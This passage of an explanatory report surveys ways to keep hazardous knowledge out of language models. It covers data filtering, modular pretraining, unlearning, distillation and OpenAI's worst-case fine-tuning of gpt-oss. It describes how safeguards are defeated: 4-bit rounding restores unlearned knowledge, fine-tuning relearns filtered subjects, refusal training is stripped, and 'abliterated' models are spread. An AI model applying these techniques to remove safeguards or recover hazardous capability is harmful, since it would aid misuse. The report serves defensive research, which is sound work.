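Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can be durable when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but that it has failed for some narrower scientific topics. A model may be able to fill a small gap from what it knows about the surrounding field.

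Computer security is an even harder case, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills and a model learns them from ordinary code. A filter could remove articles about famous attacks, but it could not remove the ability to spot mistakes in a program without making the model a poor programmer. A developer who wants a model to be good at coding but bad at hacking therefore cannot expect filtering to work as well as it did for O'Brien and colleagues in biology.

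### Filtering word by word

Finer filters might separate useful text from dangerous text more cleanly. If a document filter is meant to keep a model from learning medicine, and a history of a city includes one paragraph on how its doctors treated cholera, the filter has to keep or discard the whole history. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

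A small classifier marks each medical token. It uses the words on both sides because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. The next step is either loss masking, which leaves the marked tokens visible to the model but does not train it to predict them, or removal, which replaces them with a placeholder.

For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford express the loss as a slowdown:

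slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. So an unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the training to predict medical text as well as the model with token removal. The exact figure is uncertain because it seems to rely on extending the trend beyond the models they trained, the smallest of which should have used only about 900 times less computing than the largest. But other tests also showed a large effect, with the filtered models scoring close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The filters did no noticeable harm to performance in other sciences or the humanities.

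Token removal also made it easier to train the model to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal declined new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in needless refusals. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

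This seems to conflict with the results on toxicity, where models needed to see toxic text to reject it. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can decline medical questions just by noticing that the subject is unfamiliar, whereas toxic remarks consist of familiar words. As this explanation implies, the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about infectious diseases but answer those about the brain.

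### How much fine-tuning it takes depends on the test

Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each of the largest models needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one given an unlearning method after pretraining. The ratio was 3 for loss masking and 13 for token removal. The advantage of document filtering was therefore much smaller than the more than tenfold advantage over circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues report.

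In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test on a model with about one billion weights, whose training data had gone through a document filter. The filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 305 million.

The experiments differ in several ways, including subject, filters and model size, but the most likely reason for such a large gap is that they measured recovery differently. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but it needs the facts to answer questions about the subject. The number of tokens a filter withstands therefore means little without a description of what the model could do afterwards.

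Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds a second defence during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, the model takes one step on some of the medical documents that the filter removed. This step changes the weights to make the next token less probable, whereas an ordinary step makes it more probable. The billion-weight model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, over 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The factor was 3 for a model with 113 million weights and 13.5 for one with 521 million.

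The method barely worsened general text prediction, although the model answered biology questions somewhat less well than with filtering alone. It is a promising addition to filtering because its advantage grows with model size, but even two million tokens is a small amount of fine-tuning. Nobody has yet tried the method on a model as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

### One model with removable knowledge

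Filtering withholds the same knowledge from every user of a model. A developer who wants one version for a vaccine laboratory and another for the public would have to pretrain two models, which is why Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument". *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAM, which stores each sensitive subject in a part of the network that the developer can delete.

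GRAM adds a small module to every layer for each subject. Training on a virology text always updates the virology module, but updates the rest of the network only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Each module can be present or absent, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

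Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and fine-tuning on about half a million tokens restored no more of the missing ability than it did in a model trained on filtered data. For an open release, a developer could publish the weights without the sensitive modules and keep the full version on its own servers. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

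Roland and colleagues trained the computer-security module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar papers. They did not test whether it could break into computer systems, so the result does not show that GRAM can separate hacking from programming. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or GRAM to separate cleanly.

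### Larger models

Three sets of experiments found that filtering removes more ability as models grow. Rathi and Radford found this in models with up to 1.8 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues in models with up to 5 billion. Maiwald and colleagues found it in protein language models, which read chains of amino acids instead of words. They trained these models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. In all three sets, the filtered models improved more slowly on the sensitive subject as they grew than the unfiltered ones did.

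It is less clear whether larger models are also harder to retrain. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000, as the models became nine times larger. In the protein models, the cost rose with size, but restoring even the largest took less than $80 of computing. Most of the data an attacker would need for this is public, so getting it would not be much of an obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models became good at predicting the proteins of a virus family only after training on that family, so they suggest controlling access to such data as well as to the models.

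Larger models may also need stricter filters, because a model that learns more from each document could pick up a subject from the few documents a filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how much more filtering this would require. OpenAI filtered the training data of its much larger open-weight model gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a finding that the filtering was ineffective.

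No controlled comparison described here uses models larger than O'Brien and colleagues', which have 6.9 billion weights. The computing contract for their pretraining runs cost $476,000, which is expensive for a public research project. Large AI companies can afford much bigger experiments, but Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the companies avoid describing their pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risks, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly they filter their data.

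## Removing knowledge from a trained model, and what 4-bit rounding brings back

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer who discovers afterwards that a model has learned unwanted material. Unlearning means training the finished model further to try to remove that knowledge, though Casper and colleagues warn that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Many unlearned models stop producing the unwanted material, but in 2024 researchers found that rounding the weights to four bits could bring most of it back. Some newer methods still work after rounding, and two approaches that need more compute have resisted retraining about as well as filtering, at least in small models.

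### A forgetting term and a retaining term

Most unlearning methods use one set of text to forget and another to retain, and minimise

loss = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget is high when the model can still reproduce the text it should forget, L_retain is the prediction error on the text it should retain, and α sets the balance between the two.

In gradient ascent, the simplest version, L_forget is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. Suppose it gives a word in a novel a probability of 0.9, so L_forget is −0.1. Cutting the probability to 0.01 lowers L_forget to −4.6. If this also raises L_retain from 1.0 to 1.2, then with α = 1 the total falls from 0.9 to −3.4, so training favours the change even though the model now predicts the text it should retain less well. Because a logarithm has no lower limit, gradient ascent without a retaining term can continue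 until it ruins the model. A gentler method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats the text as a bad answer and makes it less likely than in a frozen copy of the original model.

Developers also limit the damage by changing the weights in small steps. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that unlearning typically uses a learning rate at least ten times lower than ordinary training. Small steps and a retaining term together keep the unlearned weights very close to the originals.

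### What came back at four bits

Zhang and colleagues used the MUSE benchmark, in which a model learns a collection of text through fine-tuning and then has to unlearn part of it. One collection consists of BBC news articles. The other contains the Harry Potter novels, which the model should forget, and pages from a fan encyclopedia, which it should retain. The researchers tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with either of two retaining terms. One term trains the model on the retained text, and the other penalises predictions on that text that differ from the original model's.

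To measure memorisation, they gave each model the opening of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the original text. The table shows these scores for the novels, and the models' scores on questions about the retained pages.

| Model | Memorisation, full precision | Memorisation, 8 bits | Memorisation, 4 bits | Retained knowledge, full precision and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
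| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9, 50.5 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5, 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2, 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, matching predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7, 51.3 |
| NPO, training on retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6, 53.2 |
| NPO, matching predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1, 50.4 |

Across both collections, methods with a retaining term left an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge in the model at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit rounding. Eight-bit rounding changed little. On the news articles, AWQ and GPTQ restored about as much of the knowledge as simple rounding did.

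These percentages slightly overstate the recovery. For gradient ascent with matched predictions, Zhang and colleagues report 13 per cent before rounding and about 89 per cent after it. The second figure is 75.6 / 85.3, the four-bit unlearned model's score divided by the four-bit original's. Dividing by the full-precision original's score instead would give 76 per cent.

Rounding to four bits undid the side effects of unlearning as well as the unlearning itself. Unlearning had damaged the knowledge the model was meant to retain, and rounding usually makes a model worse, yet three of the four scores for retained knowledge rose at four bits. All four ended up between 50.4 and 53.2, close to the original model's 50.5 at four bits. Gradient ascent without a retaining term stayed at zero on memorisation at every precision, but it also scored zero on retained knowledge.

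The experiment was a severe test in one respect, because it measured word-for-word recall of text the model had just learned through fine-tuning. The results may differ for hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

### Why rounding restores the old weights

In the earlier group of weights, where the largest in magnitude is −0.80, the gap between neighbouring values was 0.10 at four bits. At eight bits it is 0.80 / 128 = 0.00625. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.31 after a small change and after a larger one.

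| Version | Weight | Rounded to 8 bits | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.3125 | 0.30 |
| After a small change | 0.33 | 0.33125 | 0.30 |
| After a larger change | 0.37 | 0.36875 | 0.40 |

At four bits, the small change disappears and the model gets its old weight back. At eight bits, it survives.

A small change to a weight can survive rounding if the weight is close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it. *QUAIL* (2026) describes the loss of a change as probabilistic when the change is smaller than half the gap between adjacent rounded values. If the weights are evenly spread, a change of a fifth of the gap moves about one weight in five across a boundary.

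Real changes are far smaller than that. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compared several unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found typical weight changes 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between values in a common four-bit format. By the same reasoning, at most about one weight in 47 would round differently from the original, and with some methods fewer than one in 800.

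### Larger and better-placed changes

One remedy is to change the weights more. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and, to limit the damage, updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten. With this method, SURE, the four-bit model's memorisation scores for the novels fell from a range of 17.9–75.6 to 0–16.4. But one version's truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and its factual knowledge score fell from 6.7 to zero. The results also depended heavily on the settings.

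*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses LoRA to concentrate the change, and reports that more of the unlearning survives rounding than with ordinary fine-tuning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports some of the best figures on MUSE. Its four-bit model scored 0.9 for memorisation of the novels, compared with 94.0 for the four-bit original. Its score on questions about the news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 after rounding, still below the 35.4 scored by a four-bit model never trained on those articles.

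Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, sets a minimum size for each change:

1. Find the layers that contribute most to the model's answers on the unwanted subject.
2. Train only those layers to forget, leaving alone the weights that matter most for retained knowledge.
3. Enlarge every change that is smaller than the narrowest gap between four-bit values until it equals that gap.

After four-bit rounding, the model's accuracy on hazardous biology fell by a further four points instead of recovering, and its score on general knowledge stayed within three points of the original model's. The third step does not guarantee that the changes survive rounding, although Sadhu and colleagues claim it does. The format's values are unevenly spaced, so a change as large as the narrowest gap can still be rounded away where the gap is wider. Their program also estimates the gap only to within a factor of ten.

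Rounding had restored much less knowledge in this setting to begin with. Models that had really forgotten hazardous biology under the older methods regained at most 5 or 7 points of accuracy on it (the paper gives different figures in different passages). *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) likewise found that unlearning was much less stable under rounding on MUSE than on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method whose effect on WMDP scores survived eight-bit and four-bit rounding, though four-bit rounding somewhat reduced the model's general usefulness. The 83 per cent figure therefore should not be applied to unlearned weapons knowledge.

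Rounding to four bits can still bring removed knowledge back. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven methods on facts about fictitious authors. Rounding to eight bits restored none of the facts, but rounding to four bits restored many of them in the models that had really stopped producing them. The method that removed the facts best at full precision was the most fragile. Some methods look robust only because they barely change the model. In 94 experiments by Sadhu and colleagues, methods of this kind lowered accuracy on the unwanted material by an average of 1.6 points. When the researchers applied them more strongly to Llama, accuracy on hazardous biology fell to about the level of guessing, but so did accuracy on general knowledge.

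Unlearning that survives rounding may still not survive retraining. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a random change can move the weights far and ruin the model without removing any particular knowledge. It finds that resistance to relearning depends on whether the change affects the weights that matter for the unwanted knowledge and spares the rest. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) reports that cruder training algorithms make unlearning more robust to later changes in the weights, although the crudest forget less precisely. A method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduced how much models relearned about biology and computer security without lowering their general scores. All these methods start from weights that contain the knowledge.

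### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that two models can behave almost identically and still differ in what they retain. The researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another of the same size on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their predictions nearly matched, even on Korean text. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had almost completely unlearned Korean. Yet when both models were fine-tuned on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model.

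The researchers also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only one, and it relearned Korean about as slowly. They saw the same pattern in a model with 300 million weights when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Training one model to imitate another's predictions is called distillation. The student minimises

distance = Σ p log(p / q)

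where p is the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token and q is the student's. If the teacher gives two tokens 0.7 and 0.3 and the student gives each 0.5, the distance is 0.08, and it reaches zero when the predictions match. A fresh student can learn only what shows in the teacher's predictions, so knowledge that the teacher has but never displays stays behind. The student's weights were also never close to the original's, so rounding should have no old weights to restore.

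A developer can therefore unlearn first and distil afterwards. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, then attacked the distilled student models with 500 steps of fine-tuning at ten learning rates and counted the attacker's best result. The students resisted relearning much better than the unlearned teachers, and in some cases almost as well as models trained on filtered data. The benefit was smaller when the teacher was poor. One unlearning method left a model with 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 per cent for the best method, and its student resisted relearning less well.

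Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.5 and a random number of 0.2 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Distillation then repairs the copy until it regains at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retained tasks, or until the training text runs out. A larger α removes more of the old knowledge but makes the repair take longer.

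At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of filtering with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed to retrain a model on filtered data. It also required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text. Including the original training, the total is at least 1.6 times the computing used in one pretraining run. UNDO therefore saves computing for a developer who already has a model to fix, but not for one who can still filter the data before training.

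The method did less well on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and computer security. Both became harder to relearn, but the model's general knowledge score fell by about five points, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general knowledge. They had to keep the damage light (α = 0.25), because with α = 0.6 the repaired model scored 25 per cent on a four-choice test of general knowledge, no better than guessing.

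The researchers attribute this to too little repair training, which is plausible. At α = 0.6, the small models needed 20 to 35 per cent of their pretraining text to recover. The same share for Gemma-2-2B would be at least 400 billion tokens, but the researchers used 300 million. Large companies often distil their models anyway to make them cheaper to run, and could unlearn first at little extra cost. No experiment described here shows how well this works on models as large as theirs.

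### Weights that a developer can delete

Gradient routing controls where a model stores unwanted knowledge during training, so there is no need to search for it afterwards. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), researchers trained a model with 0.7 billion weights so that 20 tokens related to virology updated only a small set of MLP units in its first eight layers, and then deleted those units. Even after retraining on virology text, the model's loss was 0.182 higher on text about hazardous biology and only 0.032 higher on ordinary web text, which means the typical probability of the correct token was about 17 and 3 per cent lower, respectively. The deleted units had evidently stored much more knowledge of the subject than the 20 tokens themselves.

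In December 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and their colleagues published an improved version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology:

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for biology, here one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units.
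2. On articles labelled as biology, let the whole model make predictions but update only the reserved weights.
3. On a randomly chosen tenth of the other articles, set the reserved weights to zero and train the rest of the model, so that it learns to work without them.
4. On the remaining nine tenths, train the whole model normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

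The researchers then fine-tuned the model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared SGTM with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on the unwanted subject, and with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The last two columns show how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of text equally well.

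| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used | Computing penalty, general knowledge | Computing penalty, related sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | – | – |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | −15% | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 5% | 38% |

SGTM resisted relearning for as long as the strict filter did and preserved more of the related sciences. The filters' penalties for general knowledge are negative, meaning that performance improved, because the filtered models were trained on more general text in the time saved. SGTM's resistance may be partly because its general ability was lower. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a weakly filtered model early, so that its general ability matched SGTM's, the two relearned biology at similar rates in the later stages of the attack.

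SGTM's main advantage over filtering is its tolerance of labelling errors. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, they also tend to absorb unlabelled text about it. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model with 64 million weights, from which they removed Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it:

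965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067

So the model kept less than 1 per cent of what the unlabelled text could have taught it. If a filter had missed the same text, the model could have learned all of it. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

GRAM, the method with a removable module for each subject, has the same advantage. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their data, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did. They caution that real labelling errors may not be random. A classifier that always misses the same kind of document could be a harder test.

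The evidence for SGTM comes from very small models. These are too weak for tests of dangerous knowledge, so the evidence relies on text prediction instead. The version with biology intact was also of limited use. Under the strictest masking, an ordinary model could have matched its grasp of biology with 85 per cent less computing. Looser masking narrowed this gap and still removed a substantial amount of knowledge.

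SGTM and GRAM also have to run from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to adapt the idea to already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. Hazardous text updates only designated experts, and general text updates the others while the designated ones are off. This is meant to make hazardous knowledge in the original experts fade. But attention and some shared experts stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge they hold would remain after the designated experts are deleted. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the largest gradient routing experiments so far, on models with 8 and 32 billion weights, but it targets unwanted behaviour instead of knowledge.

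### Absent or only gated

A model's answers cannot settle whether knowledge is absent, since Lee and colleagues' bilingual model gave nearly the same predictions as one that had never seen Korean. Sadhu and colleagues propose looking inside. They measure how much each connection contributes to the model's answers on a subject before and after unlearning:

divergence = total change in contributions / total original contributions

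If three connections contributed 4, 3 and 1 and still do, the divergence is 0, and the model is probably just diverting the result. If they now contribute nothing, the divergence is 1. A high value can also come from general damage to the model. When Sadhu and colleagues applied their method to randomly chosen parts of the model, the divergence was 0.74, compared with 1.14 for the parts they had identified.

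Retraining gives a more direct answer. Lee and colleagues compare a treated model with one that has only undergone ordinary unlearning and with one that never saw the material:

robustness = (treated − unlearned) / (filtered − unlearned)

Each term is a model's performance on the unwanted task after the same attack. If the unlearned model recovers to 80 per cent accuracy, the filtered one to 30 and the treated one to 40, the robustness is (40 − 80) / (30 − 80) = 0.8. A value near 0 indicates a gate. A value near 1 means that the treated model performs little better after the attack than one that never learned the subject, which is a reasonable standard for calling knowledge absent. Someone could still put the knowledge back, since fine-tuning can teach a filtered model too. Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM models to use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt.

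The comparison requires a second version of the model, trained on data that excludes the subject, and few developers of large models will pay to train one. Without it, they can still round the model's weights to four bits or fine-tune it on unrelated text. Neither adds any information about the subject, so if the knowledge returns, it had only been suppressed, but if it doesn't return, a stronger attack might still recover it.

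## gpt-oss: an open release justified by limited capability

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had trained both to refuse harmful requests, but it assumed that someone would remove those refusals and asked how dangerous the larger model could then become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained that model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it still fell short of the level OpenAI treats as high risk. OpenAI therefore justified the release by the model's limited capability rather than its refusals, though it had mostly not limited that capability on purpose.

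The larger model has 117 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company stored most of them at 4.25 bits each, so that the model fits on a single data-centre chip, and post-trained the model in that format. Users who want a four-bit copy can therefore run the file OpenAI trained to refuse, instead of quantising the model themselves, which might weaken its refusals.

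### An attacker with a large budget

Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that this tested only the published version, which a determined attacker would modify. They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The original training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $10.5 million at the $5 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for their protein models.

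To simulate this attacker, OpenAI's researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, with little loss of general ability. They then trained it further in each dangerous field, using the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. OpenAI did not release the resulting versions.

Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its best closed models, to be below that threshold. It treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in a document published on 17 July 2025, 19 days before it released gpt-oss.

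### What the training achieved in biology

The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with human experts, a version of o3 that does not refuse, and three other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score (%) | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | 20 | Higher | Lower | About equal to all three |
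| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80 | Not higher | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54 | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4 | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

The 80 per cent expert score is for the answers that most experts chose. A strong individual expert scored 63 per cent, and every model beat that score.

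The first row shows why OpenAI did not rely on refusals. The released model scored zero on the long answers because it declined to give them, so testing that version alone would have made it look harmless. After the extra training, the model did better than the experts.

The results for lab procedures support OpenAI's conclusion better. Wallace and colleagues created training data specifically to make the model better at finding mistakes in procedures, but the model still did not match the experts. A beginner in a laboratory would need help finding such mistakes, because experiments go wrong in ways that textbooks do not cover.

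The comparison with o3 is less decisive. On the multiple-choice test, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* puts the fine-tuned model a point ahead, while *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind. OpenAI tested slightly different versions for its two documents, and a gap of this size could easily be noise. SecureBio, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in, ran four more biology tests. The fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 on these, but SecureBio rated it below o3 for overall reliability and depth. "Below o3" is therefore a fair summary, but the margin was small.

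### Hacking, and the effect of trying again

Fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking achieved very little. On professional-level practice puzzles, the trained model's gain over the original was within the margin of error, and it scored 3 points below o3. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of five simulated computer networks unaided, although Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could break into all five.

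Removing refusals made no difference here because the original model had never refused these tasks. A web browser didn't help much either. The model didn't try to use it 74 per cent of the time and found something useful with it only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, which had little to do with security.

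An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with the formula for repeated attacks on TAR, plus an exponent α for how independent the attempts are:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1 and the attacker makes k = 100 attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and success is almost certain. If α is 0.5, the attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, and the chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. By this method, gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. That many attempts on a live system would probably alert its owner, but someone searching published code for flaws on a private machine could make them without any company noticing.

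### Half the biology data

OpenAI did try to limit the model's knowledge. It reused a filter from GPT-4o that removes text related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cut several collections of biology text by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They trained o4-mini not to refuse requests, as they had gpt-oss, and expected it to do better than gpt-oss in biology, but it did not. gpt-oss scored about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

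This result led Casper and colleagues to call the filtering ineffective. The result is compatible with the large effect of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter discarded every document it flagged, whereas a model will probably still learn a fact if filtering only reduces the number of documents about it from forty to twenty. The comparison is also loose, since gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways, and OpenAI did not train a second gpt-oss on the unfiltered data.

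Wallace and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, because an attacker who restored the missing biology text might gain little. But they did not test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents among the methods that could make the model more dangerous than they measured. The experiment is weak evidence about filtering in general, but it shows that filtering data may not measurably limit a model's capability, so developers who rely on it have to test whether it did.

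### The argument from marginal risk

Besides the absolute claim that gpt-oss was below High, OpenAI argued that the release would add little to what attackers could already download. This is an argument from marginal risk:

marginal risk = harm possible with the release − harm possible without it

Withholding a model deprives honest users and hardly hinders an attacker if an equally capable one is already available. OpenAI's comparison was also cautious in that Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. The rivals would presumably have scored higher if fine-tuned the same way, so the real difference was probably smaller than the measured one.

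However, the answer depends on what other companies have released. SecureBio compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the best open model available, and found gpt-oss generally better, by 3 to 5 points on average when both could browse the web. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still working on its assessment. OpenAI added them to its own tests and found them competitive, so it could say that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The same model would have been a bigger advance a few weeks earlier. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release, so OpenAI was comparing gpt-oss with models whose own worst-case risk nobody had published.

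Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, anything above 70 is unacceptable, and each new release scores 3 points higher than the last. The seventh release scores 71, but a developer who looks only at marginal risk would approve it because its increase is no larger than any of the previous six. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should consider absolute risk too. OpenAI applied both standards, which makes its argument much stronger than a claim that others have already done the damage.

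The absolute claim has a different weakness, because it covers only the abilities that OpenAI managed to bring out. Three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. Even so, the training data was small, the hacking practice included no real undiscovered flaws, and the software around the model was basic. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a browser, so connecting the same weights to a better search tool could make them more useful later. In hacking, the model mainly lacked persistence and organisation, and software that divides a job into smaller tasks and tracks progress might help. Casper and colleagues point out that such untapped abilities are poorly understood in open-weight models.

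These uncertainties would matter less if OpenAI could withdraw the model, as it withdrew the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. By March 2026, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and no one can retrieve those copies. The assessment has to remain correct despite every new tool and training method that appears while copies are in use. Because a developer can't reverse a premature release, whereas waiting too long only loses some months of use, a narrow margin below the threshold is harder to defend for an open model than for a closed one.

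### What outsiders gain

Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. According to the NTIA, a US government agency, open weights let less wealthy groups take part in AI research, reduce a few large companies' control of the market, and let people use a model without sharing their data. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents "mass concentration of power", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. OpenAI argues that clinics with little money or strict privacy requirements could run gpt-oss-120b themselves, and that the model came close to o3 on a test of realistic health conversations.

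Open releases also help safety research. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the best available. Arditi and colleagues needed model weights to find the refusal direction, and Qi and colleagues needed them to show that TAR fails. Without open models, the public would have to take most developers' word for how well their safeguards work.

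These are good reasons to have capable open models, but weaker reasons to release a particular model before anyone has tested its worst case, since most of the benefits would still be there a few months later. Thinking Machines Lab, which has released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, takes a similar position. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends that developers choose the most open form of release the evidence supports, proceed in stages and help defenders prepare.

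### Thousands of stripped copies

OpenAI's assumption that refusals would not last has proved realistic. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits a model's weights directly to suppress refusals. It used to take a senior specialist, but an expert quoted in the report said anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

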